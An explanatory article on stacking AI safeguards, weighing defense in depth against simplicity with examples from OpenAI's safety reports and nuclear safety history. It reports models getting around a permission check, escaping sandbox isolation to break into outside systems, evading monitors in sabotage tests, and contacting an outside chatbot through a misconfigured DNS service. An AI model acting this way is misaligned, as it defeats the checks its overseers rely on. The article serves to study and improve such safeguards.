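# Layered AI safeguards: when more layers help and when their complexity costs too much

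## What a stack of AI safeguards is

An AI safeguard is any measure that people use to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to decline dangerous requests, scanning its answers with a filter, or restricting who may open an account. Large developers do not rely on any single safeguard, so they apply several to the same model, and one may catch what another misses. Each safeguard is called a layer, and the whole set, including its order and settings, is called a stack.

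The same model can be used in different stacks. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model, except that Fable also has classifiers. A classifier is a model, often a small one, that scores text as harmful or harmless. Comparing the safety of the two products therefore means comparing their stacks.

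OpenAI described its own stack twice between September and November 2026, in enough detail to follow a request through it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18), the newer account, covers four groups of safeguards: model alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), sandboxing (limits on the files, tools and networks it can reach), blocking safeguards and monitoring. If one layer breaks, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can step in, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The older account, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is longer. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Astra needed a long one because it was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right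 tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks Astra for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. The request is dual-use, meaning it could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to build a weapon.

The first layer checks the account, before any software reads the request. OpenAI runs a program that lets vetted life-science organizations get help that other users cannot, though OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous help. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on where the risk looks higher. In cybersecurity, it does this for accounts it has assessed as risky. Because an access check depends on identity and history, it does not protect against a thief who has taken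 over a trusted researcher's account, a case that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

The next step is to screen the text. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology or cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. A slower, more capable model then examines only the conversations that do, including the one with the virus question. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Screening can also use cruder tools. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

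Then the model itself reads the request. Through training, it has learned to refuse some requests outright and answer others only in part. It can use the whole conversation, so it is better than a word list at telling a student's question from a request for harmful instructions. This layer is also the target of jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", with the aim that an input that gets past the model will not automatically get past the classifiers too. Separate training does not by itself show that this aim has been met.

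While Astra writes its answer, OpenAI may run a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to each word). OpenAI calls its version an activation classifier. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. If the check confirms the harm, the answer stops; otherwise the text resumes. OpenAI uses this only for higher-risk cases. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so its engineers have to train and tune the probes again for each one.

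The slower model from the cascade, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the generated answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high-risk. This layer is stricter than the answering model's own training. For example, OpenAI says it restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, even where the answering model would have given it. A virologist on an ordinary account could therefore receive no answer even though the model had generated one.

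The last layer reviews accounts after the conversation. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, tighten its settings, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban it. This review can consider much more than a filter on a single answer can. OpenAI warns that a user can combine steps that are each permissible, spread over sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. According to 日本時事新聞, the advantage of the later review is that investigators can collect information across several accounts. OpenAI also assumes that a would-be bioweapon maker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer. This assumption matters because a later ban doesn't prevent harm that requires only one answer.

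### Extra layers for agents

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by running code, moving files, or sending messages. It can cause harm through its actions as well as its answers. This can happen even without a harmful request, because the model may go beyond what the user asked for.

One remedy is a permission check on each action. OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review every proposed tool call against the approved scope before it runs. It also tells them to hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval and to fail closed, so that nothing proceeds when the reviewer is unavailable. OpenAI says these checks are separate from its own safeguards. Part of an agent's stack therefore belongs to the developer, and perhaps no single party can see all of it.

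OpenAI employees who use the coding agent Codex normally work with a check called Auto-Review, which judges risky operations and sends them back to the user. OpenAI tested how its models react when this check denies an operation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get around the denial in 7.3% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in the check, which the testers had configured poorly. Astra made no such attempt. Unlike a content filter, which mostly faces human attackers, a permission check may have to stop the model it restrains from getting around it.

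The agent runs inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment with limited permissions. For research models, OpenAI nests three barriers: the sandbox itself, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them, reached the internet through an internal service for software packages, and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports, and it now monitors all internal use that involves tools.

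An external misalignment monitor also checks Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. The monitor runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The test was deliberately hostile, but the result bears directly on how much protection this layer offers against a misaligned model.

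OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages of a model's life. During research, when nobody yet knows how well the model's training has worked, it relies on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's code, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, it also relies on investigation after the fact.

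### Misses and false refusals

A layer can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful request that it lets through. A false refusal is a harmless request that gets no answer because a safeguard blocked it or the model declined. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured both on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. It used biology requests that it had sorted in advance into those the system should refuse and those it should answer.

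| Request | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 82.9% | 17.1% (misses) |
| Harmless | 4.7% (false refusals) | 95.3% |

On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 33.8% of the harmful requests and refused 1% of the harmless ones. Astra halved the misses but refused harmless requests almost five times as often. Which system is better depends on how much harm a miss does, which the table does not measure. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers Sol should not have given varied substantially in risk. False refusals also affect work outside biology. Before the launch, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no evident link to cybersecurity.

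The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a layer lets through, and it means little unless the reader knows which cases were tested. With every layer except its trained refusals switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time on OpenAI's ordinary test of severe biology requests, but it refused only 10.3% of severe biology requests that attacking models had rewritten as jailbreaks. Those attacks targeted earlier GPT models, so a poor score was to be expected. OpenAI cautions that they do not resemble normal traffic, though they may well resemble what a determined attacker sends. Astra scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the two tests.

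The most important measure of a stack is its joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. If the layers failed independently, this rate would be the product of their separate miss rates. Tests of the model alone, such as those behind the jailbreak figures above, cannot measure it.

### Blocking, altering and reporting

Layers also differ in how they respond to what they find. Some block, as when the safety reasoner withholds an answer or a permission check denies a tool call. A veto layer is one that can only block and doesn't change what the other layers read or do. Adding one to a stack cannot let any extra harmful requests through, but it may block harmless ones.

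Other layers alter the input or the output. Anthropic's system, for example, switches some biology questions to a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's testing. OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary is also this kind of layer, since it changes how the model behaves and therefore what later layers receive. The guarantee that holds for a veto layer does not apply to these layers, because changing what other layers receive can make those layers more or less effective.

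A reporting layer writes a log or alerts a person but doesn't act on the request itself, so its value depends on what that person does and how fast. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research agent used a misconfigured DNS service, part of the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocking mechanisms in two independent layers. It also has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but only if a person or system gives that order.

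The same software can fall into different classes in different products. In ChatGPT and Codex, the misalignment monitor can pause a conversation. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, it can only send an alert, because those requests carry no identifier linking them into one conversation. In an older interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time, the monitor does not run. A list of a stack's layers can therefore overstate the protection a particular user's request receives.

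### Two rules in conflict

Defense in depth is the rule that safety should survive the failure of any single protection. It began as the military practice of placing one defensive line behind another, and nuclear engineers adopted it for the barriers between a reactor's fuel and the public. Economy of mechanism is the rule that a protection should be as small and simple as possible, so that people can check it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it down for computer security in 1975.

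Adding a probe follows the rule of depth but makes it harder to keep to the rule of simplicity. The probe may catch an answer that everything else missed. However, the developer must retrain it for every model, choose a threshold, and test how it behaves alongside the existing layers.

The strain most affects assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is safe enough. Assurance differs from safety because a developer might lack good grounds for trusting a stack that stops every attack, or might feel sure of one that has a hole in it. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out their grounds for confidence in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats such a document as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges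 that matching the rigor of those industries will be hard. A safety case for a stack would need evidence of what each layer catches and how it behaves when the layers around it fail.

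## The case for adding layers

Adding layers can help because every available safeguard has flaws. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that technical safeguards are improving but still do not reliably prevent harm in every setting. Preventing certain harms may therefore take defense in depth, such as combining a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. They write that layering flawed techniques "can offer much stronger protection against risks".

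Developers, including OpenAI, have come to the same view. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that developers were adopting defense in depth to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. Nuclear safety bodies have held this view the longest and state it most strictly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Defense in depth* rules out relying only on one layer, "no matter how robust" it is.

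### The multiplication argument

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of the harmful requests that reach them, and attackers send 10,000. The first layer lets 1,000 through, the second lets through 100 of those, and the third lets through 10. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. To get the same result from a single layer, a developer would have to make its miss rate a hundred times lower than that of any of these three.

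Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that one layer's miss does not change the chance that another layer misses the same request. The second layer catches 90% of harmful requests in general, but it may catch a smaller share of the 1,000 that got past the first, because those are not a random sample. If they got through because someone wrote them in an unusual cipher, the second layer may also fail to read them.

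If all three layers miss the same 10% of requests, the joint miss rate stays at 10% and the second and third layers add nothing. If the second and third layers each catch half of what reaches them, 250 of the 10,000 requests get through, or 2.5%. That is 25 times the headline figure of 0.1%, but still a quarter of the miss rate of one layer. The joint rate can also be lower than 0.1%, since layers whose misses never overlap would together miss nothing. Three layers that each miss 10% can therefore have a joint miss rate anywhere from 0% to 10%, and only evidence about how their misses overlap can narrow that range.

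Advocates often argue for layers with an example instead of a formula. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history written for the NRC, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) say that a ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much effort goes into perfecting the single engine. This is a claim about what effort can achieve in practice, since a good enough single engine would be more reliable than the four together. If each of the four fails on one voyage in ten, independently, all four fail on one voyage in 10,000, so a single engine that failed once in 100,000 voyages would be safer. The claim also depends on the engines not sharing a cause of failure, such as contaminated fuel, which is why Drouin and colleagues add that mixing engine types, such as nuclear steam and diesel, would make a total failure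 even less likely.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate layering with public health, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk of infection substantially. They also draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. Both comparisons fit accidents better than attacks, because an attacker, unlike a virus, can search for a request that gets past every layer.

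### How nuclear regulation orders its levels

Nuclear engineers try to design their lines of defense to be independent. In 1957, a US government study of reactor accidents argued that even the destruction of a reactor's core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defense also failed. Designers at first generally worked with three levels of defense, but extended the scheme to five after studying severe accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out the five levels in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

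| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management |
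| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant |

Each level takes effect when the one before it fails. Prevention has priority because a plant becomes harder to predict the further it moves from normal operation, so early measures generally work better than late ones. The later levels exist because prevention will sometimes fail. The group considered dismissing off-site emergency plans inconsistent with defense in depth, even where the first four levels should make those plans unnecessary.

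The group called independence between the levels "a key element" because one failure, or even several, should not spread and disable the remaining levels. In *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, Drouin (2016) uses pumps to explain how engineers pursue this goal. Redundancy means installing several pumps instead of one. Independence means giving each pump its own pipes and compartment, so that a flood in one room does not stop them all. Diversity means driving some with motors and others with steam, so that a fault in one design does not affect the rest. By this standard, three copies of the same classifier would be redundant but hardly independent or diverse.

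Full independence isn't always possible. No separate level of defense can deal with a reactor's pressure vessel suddenly bursting, for example, so IAEA guidance calls for extra precautions in the choice of materials, inspection and design margins. The IAEA addendum *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) reports that experience since 1996 has shown a need for stronger implementation of defense in depth at all levels, including adequate independence between them.

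The nuclear documents also include a real example of multiplying probabilities. For future plants, the 1996 guidance assumed a chance of severe core damage below 1 in 100,000 per year of operation. It then assumed that the chance of a major release requiring a rapid response outside the plant would be at least ten times lower, or about 1 in a million. The factor of ten applies to accidents in which the core is already badly damaged, so it estimates how well the later defenses work after the earlier ones have failed. The simple AI calculation uses an assumption in place of this estimate. According to the IAEA addendum, probabilities much smaller than these would be difficult to validate.

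According to IAEA guidance, when a plant has several independent levels of protection, each component needs only moderate reliability, so its failures are common enough for engineers to observe and count. The same applies to AI safeguards. If a layer misses 10% of harmful requests, a test of 300 would show about 30 misses, enough for a usable estimate. If a layer misses 0.1%, the same test would most likely show none, and the developer could not tell that layer from one several times worse. The developer would still need evidence that the layers' misses are independent, because these tests measure each layer separately.

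Some AI stacks are also narrow compared with the defences of a nuclear plant. An input filter, a trained refusal and an output filter all try to stop the same harmful answer, so they resemble several pumps at one level of a plant's defences more than several levels. Bengio and colleagues describe a broader set of layers that includes organizational and social measures, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack, which would still work after a model had given a dangerous answer. They also point out that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. Without a target like 1 in 100,000, a developer has no obvious point at which to stop adding layers.

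### Reasons that need less than full independence

If the case rested on multiplication alone, it would collapse wherever layers shared many of their misses. Several other arguments ask for less.

One reason to add layers is that no known safeguard is good enough alone. Bengio and colleagues cite a public effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models of the time, and they give a weakness for each safeguard they review. Filters are vulnerable to some attacks, monitors of a model's written reasoning can be unreliable, and human overseers tend to trust AI systems too much. Newer models resist attack better, as GPT-6 Astra's score of 98.2% on OpenAI's biology jailbreaks showed. But an attacker can keep trying, and someone who sent fifty prompts drawn at random from a test with that result would have about a 60% chance of at least one success. If several layers together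 missed only 0.1% of the same prompts, the chance would be about 5%. Layers that share some of their misses would leave the attacker with a chance between those two figures, but they may still be worth having when the harm is severe.

Different threats also call for different layers. OscarD (2025) gives an example from biosecurity in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing about a pandemic that starts in animals, while watching for animal diseases may miss one that people engineer. AI agents also present several kinds of danger. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) match controls to each stage of an agent's work: input filters when it takes in information, checks of its plan against the rules, permission gates and sandboxes when it acts, and tests for anomalies afterwards.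 A sandbox cannot stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, and a content filter may not flag a command that deletes the wrong files. It hardly matters if the two miss some of the same cases, since each is there for cases the other was never meant to catch. This argument supports having at least one layer per threat, but it leaves open whether any threat needs two.

The hedging argument supports a second layer against the same threat. Drouin bases defense in depth on the fact that "our knowledge is imperfect", and the NRC counts a lack of operating experience with new technologies among the uncertainties that layers should compensate for. Frontier AI is also a new technology with little operating experience. US law now applies this reasoning in an optional licensing framework for reactors, which took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework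 for advanced reactors*. The framework's *§ 53.250* requires plants to have defense in depth to compensate for uncertainties in the safety analysis, including those about the state of knowledge and the performance of equipment and staff.

An invented example shows how much such doubt can matter. A developer measures a filter's miss rate at 0.1% but allows a 5% chance that attackers will find a flaw that makes the filter useless. The expected miss rate is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so improving the filter's measured performance would barely lower it. Adding a mediocre second layer, which misses 10% of attacks but does not share the flaw, would lower the expected miss rate to about 0.5% if that layer catches its usual share of what the filter lets through. This result would change little even if the layers shared many ordinary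 misses, as long as the flaw didn't disable both.

That condition can fail. According to Drouin and colleagues, the NRC's review of Three Mile Island concluded that unforeseen interactions and undetected common faults limit how far anyone can trust any level of prevention. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that safeguards draw on partly independent observations, models and authority so that one corrupted sensor or learned component does not defeat them all.

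Layers can also give defenders more time. Drouin and colleagues point out that the original military lines were meant to delay an advancing enemy, and a delay is useful even when the line eventually breaks. OscarD adds that an attack on an outer layer can alert the defenders and use up the attacker's resources. For an AI developer, a blocked jailbreak is a warning about the account that sent it. If the attacker needs fifty attempts, the developer has up to forty-nine chances to notice before the first success. Here the layers are supposed to depend on one another, because an alarm from one triggers a response from another. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes the same point about the physical barriers around nuclear sites. They are not independent, because they all help to detect or delay an intruder, and detection and delay both need a response.

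How much a delay helps depends on how quickly someone acts. In OpenAI's September incident, stopping the research agent took two and a half hours, so a barrier that held it for one hour after the alarm would not have been enough. Delay helps even less when a single answer does the damage.

The last argument is that money spread across several layers can reduce misses more than the same money spent on one, because the easiest improvements to a safeguard usually come first and each further gain costs more. OscarD compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a country's tenth warhead adds far more than its thousandth. Suppose three independent layers each miss 20%, for a joint miss rate of 0.8%. Halving every layer's miss rate lowers the joint rate to 0.1%, and so does cutting only one layer's rate from 20% to 2.5%. Both plans involve three halvings, but the second requires all three from one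 layer, where the last is likely to be the hardest. If the layers' misses overlap, either plan gains less, but there is still reason to start with the cheap improvements. Spreading the work also makes room for people with different skills, since a policy expert cannot do much to improve a classifier.

OscarD gives two exceptions. A team with one researcher may do better by concentrating on one layer, because returns can increase with effort when the total effort is small. Some layers also achieve much more than others with the same resources. OscarD suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, testing and approving vaccines faster might have been a better use of resources than many other measures.

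### Whether layering excuses weak safeguards

One objection is that talk of depth lets people feel safe behind several poor defenses. In a comment on OscarD's essay, Chris Leong wrote that nobody could put six children in front of a tank and call it defense in depth. This is consistent with the multiplication argument, since a layer that misses everything has a miss rate of 1 and so leaves the combined miss rate unchanged. The objection also applies to less extreme cases. OscarD worries that AI safety researchers may find the main problem, making a superintelligent system share human intentions, so daunting that they build many minor defenses instead of trying to solve it.

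Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers want more than one barrier because they assume that even an excellent one can fail. On this view, they aren't choosing between many leaky barriers and one sound one, and having several is no reason to make any of them worse. Nuclear practice supports this reading. Under the IAEA guidance, a plant may not use its accident management to excuse design deficiencies at earlier levels, or run without one element of defense because it has others. A study group that reported to the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1969 endorsed defense in depth but still wanted the greatest emphasis on the first line of defense, a plant that works reliably.

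This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't settle how to spend a limited budget. As OscarD answered, several very strong layers would be ideal but may cost too much, so the choice is between a few stronger layers and a larger number of weaker ones. Suppose the same money buys either one layer that misses 1% or three that each miss 30%. Even if their misses were fully independent, the three together would let through 2.7%, so the single layer is better. If the money instead buys three layers that each miss 10%, together they could let through as little as 0.1% if their misses are independent, or as much as 10% if they all miss the same requests. They beat the single layer only if they let through less than 1% together, which can't be determined by testing each layer separately.

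## The case for fewer and simpler safeguards

Advocates of fewer safeguards argue that every added layer gives engineers more to check and attackers more places to look for a mistake. More safeguards can therefore make a system less secure, or leave nobody able to tell whether it is secure. For this reason, these advocates reject the assumption behind the multiplication argument, that an extra layer adds whatever it catches and leaves the rest of the stack unchanged.

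### Why a protection needs inspection

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for protecting data on shared computers, beginning with economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." This is good advice for any machine, but they had a special reason for applying it to protections. Somebody complains when a payroll program gets the wages wrong, but normal use won't reveal a gap in an access control that opens private files to strangers, because ordinary users don't try to open those files. Engineers have to look for the gap by reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which they can do thoroughly only when the design is small.

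Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access by default and to list the conditions for granting it. A mistake in such a list usually shuts out someone who should get in, and that person soon reports it, while a mistake in a list of things to refuse usually lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. Most AI content filters are prone to the second kind of mistake because they block only what they recognize as harmful. A virologist who is wrongly refused may write to the developer, but someone who gets dangerous instructions has no reason to.

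*A Plea for Simplicity* (Schneier, 1999) argues that "the worst enemy of security is complexity." Ordinary testing checks that a product does what it should, but a security product is useful only for what it prevents. Schneier concluded that no amount of beta testing could uncover a security flaw and that people could evaluate a system's security only by analyzing it. Every option, function, interface and connection to another product makes that analysis harder. Companies had long known that their internet programs had to be secure, for example, but they learned that Word and Excel did too when macro viruses began to spread through those programs' files. *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security* (Schneier and Vance, 2025) again argues that complex systems are both easier to attack and harder to secure.

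The claim about testing is too strong if it covers testers who attack a system on purpose. OpenAI's rewritten jailbreaks exposed a serious weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals. But such tests cannot show that no weakness remains. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

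A bigger difficulty in applying the 1975 argument to AI is that a trained classifier has no lines of code that state its rule. It is a very large set of numbers, and nobody can find the gap by reading them, even if the stack contains only one classifier. Cutting a stack from seven trained models to two would not make either of them open to the inspection that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. But it would shorten the parts that people write by hand, such as the request-routing code, the access rules and the list of exempt accounts, and the case for simplicity is strongest for those parts.

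### How interactions grow

An agent running on GPT-6 Astra may pass through about seven layers: the account check, the screening of the request, the model's trained refusals, the probe, the check on the generated answer, the developer's permission check on tool calls, and the later account review. Seven layers form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and the layers in any pair might affect each other. Each layer can also be on or off, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. An eighth layer would raise the totals to 28 pairs and 256 combinations.

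These figures leave out the layers' order and thresholds. If each of the seven layers could be off or set to one of three levels of strictness, there would be 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. Testing each with 300 harmful requests would take nearly five million requests. Different combinations occur in practice because stacks differ by product and account. For instance, OpenAI's misalignment monitor doesn't run in one of the company's older interfaces.

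In some ways, the count of 21 pairs overstates the work of testing seven layers. Engineers can cover all four on/off combinations of every pair with six well-chosen tests. Those tests could expose a fault that needs two layers to occur, though they might miss one that needs three. Many pairs are also harmless. Two veto layers, for example, cannot open a gap in each other, although together they may wrongly refuse many requests. The 21 pairs are possible sources of interference, and only tests on actual safeguards can show how often it occurs.

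Good design can further reduce the number of interactions. *Words of Warning from a Cyber-Security Guru* (1999), an article on Schneier's advice, recommends dividing software into clearly defined, separate modules so that fewer options interact. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, each program has only the powers its job requires, so fewer programs can affect one another and investigators have fewer to audit when something goes wrong. For example, a monitor that can read an agent's actions but not change its files is easier to reason about than one that can do both. These remedies allow more layers without adding as much complexity, which weakens the case for having few.

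### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar argument about industrial plants in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that when a system has complex interactions and is tightly coupled, small failures can combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Interactions are complex if parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. A system is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. A new safety device is one more part that can fail or interact with others, so on this account it may not make such a system safer.

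The parts of an AI stack interact in complex ways, but how tightly they are coupled varies. A chatbot can hold back an answer for several seconds while another model checks it, with little harm. An agent that is changing files and sending messages leaves less time for checks, especially if its monitor reviews actions as they happen instead of beforehand. Perrow's theory therefore gives more reason to worry about agents than about chatbots.

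Researchers known as high-reliability theorists dispute Perrow's pessimism. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organizations such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run complex and tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, routine reporting of small errors, and letting the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency. They also credited redundancy, including having people check one another's work, although Perrow argues that redundancy adds complexity.

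The dispute is hard to settle with accident records. Perrow's theory predicts that an accident will come eventually but not when, so a good record doesn't refute it and may owe something to luck. For AI, it is more useful to ask whether developers meet the conditions that the high-reliability theorists describe. A carrier's crew practices the same operations over and over, whereas an AI developer replaces the model in its stack every few months and has to retrain the probes each time, so its staff have much less time to learn how a particular stack behaves.

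### The Fermi 1 accident

The standard example of a safety device doing harm is the 1966 accident at Fermi 1, a nuclear power plant near Detroit. The plant's liquid sodium coolant entered at the bottom of the reactor vessel and flowed up through the fuel. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), someone pointed out late in the design that molten fuel from a meltdown might collect in one place below the core and restart the chain reaction. Engineers installed a cone-shaped guide to spread the molten fuel out, and covered the guide with six liners of zirconium, which has a high melting point.

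Two of the six liners came loose, and the sodium carried them upward. They were blocking the coolant on October 5, 1966, as the operators raised the power to 31 megawatts of heat, about 15% of the reactor's maximum at the time. Bucknor, Brunett and Grabaskas (2016), in *Toward a Mechanistic Source Term in Advanced Reactors*, report damage to four of the 105 fuel assemblies in the core. In the two where fuel melted, coolant flow had fallen to an estimated 3% of normal.

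Finding the cause took years. Engineers removed one bent liner in March 1968 and found the other that November, after draining the sodium. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, judged from the broad, flat shape of this second liner that it was the more likely cause. The liners turned out to be unnecessary, because they were installed in case all coolant flow stopped, which later analysis found to be impossible, according to Lochbaum (2013) in *Meltdown Proof*.

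The accident is good evidence that an added protection can cause the harm it is meant to limit, but it is weaker evidence for having few protections. Other layers worked when the liner failed, which is the purpose of defense in depth. Radiation alarms went off, dampers closed automatically to seal the building's ventilation, and the operators shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Fermi* page records no abnormal release to the environment.

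People could also have prevented the accident while keeping the liners. Lochbaum argues that a design review should have asked what would happen if one broke loose. The operators had warnings too. The sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25% hotter than the sodium leaving the others in June, and 40 to 47% hotter in August. The staff suspected faulty sensors, moved four fuel elements to check, and restarted the reactor. One accident also can't show how often safety devices backfire, since a liner that stayed in place for the life of a plant would not have become famous.

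The liner could do damage because it sat in the path of the coolant, which the rest of the plant needed. In an AI stack, the closest equivalent is a layer that alters what other layers receive.

### Sagan's three problems

The political scientist Scott Sagan developed Perrow's theory into a more specific warning about backups. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. In his 2004 paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan identified three ways that extra guards, or extra components of any kind, might reduce security.

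An added safeguard may cause everything else to fail, which is a form of common-cause failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, which reprints long passages from Sagan's paper, includes his example of jet engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. Suppose also that each engine fails on one flight in ten, far more often than a real one, and that the aircraft can land with a single working engine. The chance of losing the aircraft on a flight is then as follows, with a milder assumption for comparison.

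| Engines | If 40% of failures destroy the other engines | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 0.41% |

With the 40% figure, two engines are safest and four are worse than one. With 1%, three are safest and the fourth makes almost no difference. Adding engines eventually reduces safety in both columns, but when this begins depends on a percentage that is hard to estimate for rare events. Boeing had good enough data on modern engines to make this kind of calculation, and it chose two for its 777. Engineers who build redundant computer systems apply the same test without a formula. Brooker (2019) requires that a backup's complexity not reduce availability by more than the backup increases it.

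An extra guard can help the attackers, much as an extra engine can explode. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. In an AI stack, a monitoring model might similarly help an attacker if it has access to secrets or can change what an agent does, but a layer that can only veto cannot.

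Sagan's next problem is shirking. People who know that others are also on watch may take less care themselves. With two software filters, this could happen in the teams that build them, rather than in the filters themselves, if each team expects the other's filter to catch what its own misses.

How much this matters depends on how much each additional guard weakens the others. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows this with a small change to Sagan's model. Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so security falls to zero with six guards. Bunn instead had each additional guard reduce everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Six guards working independently would then be about 91% effective together. Security still declines slowly as more guards are added,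 but it never collapses. If the reduction is only 5%, six guards are more than 99% effective together.

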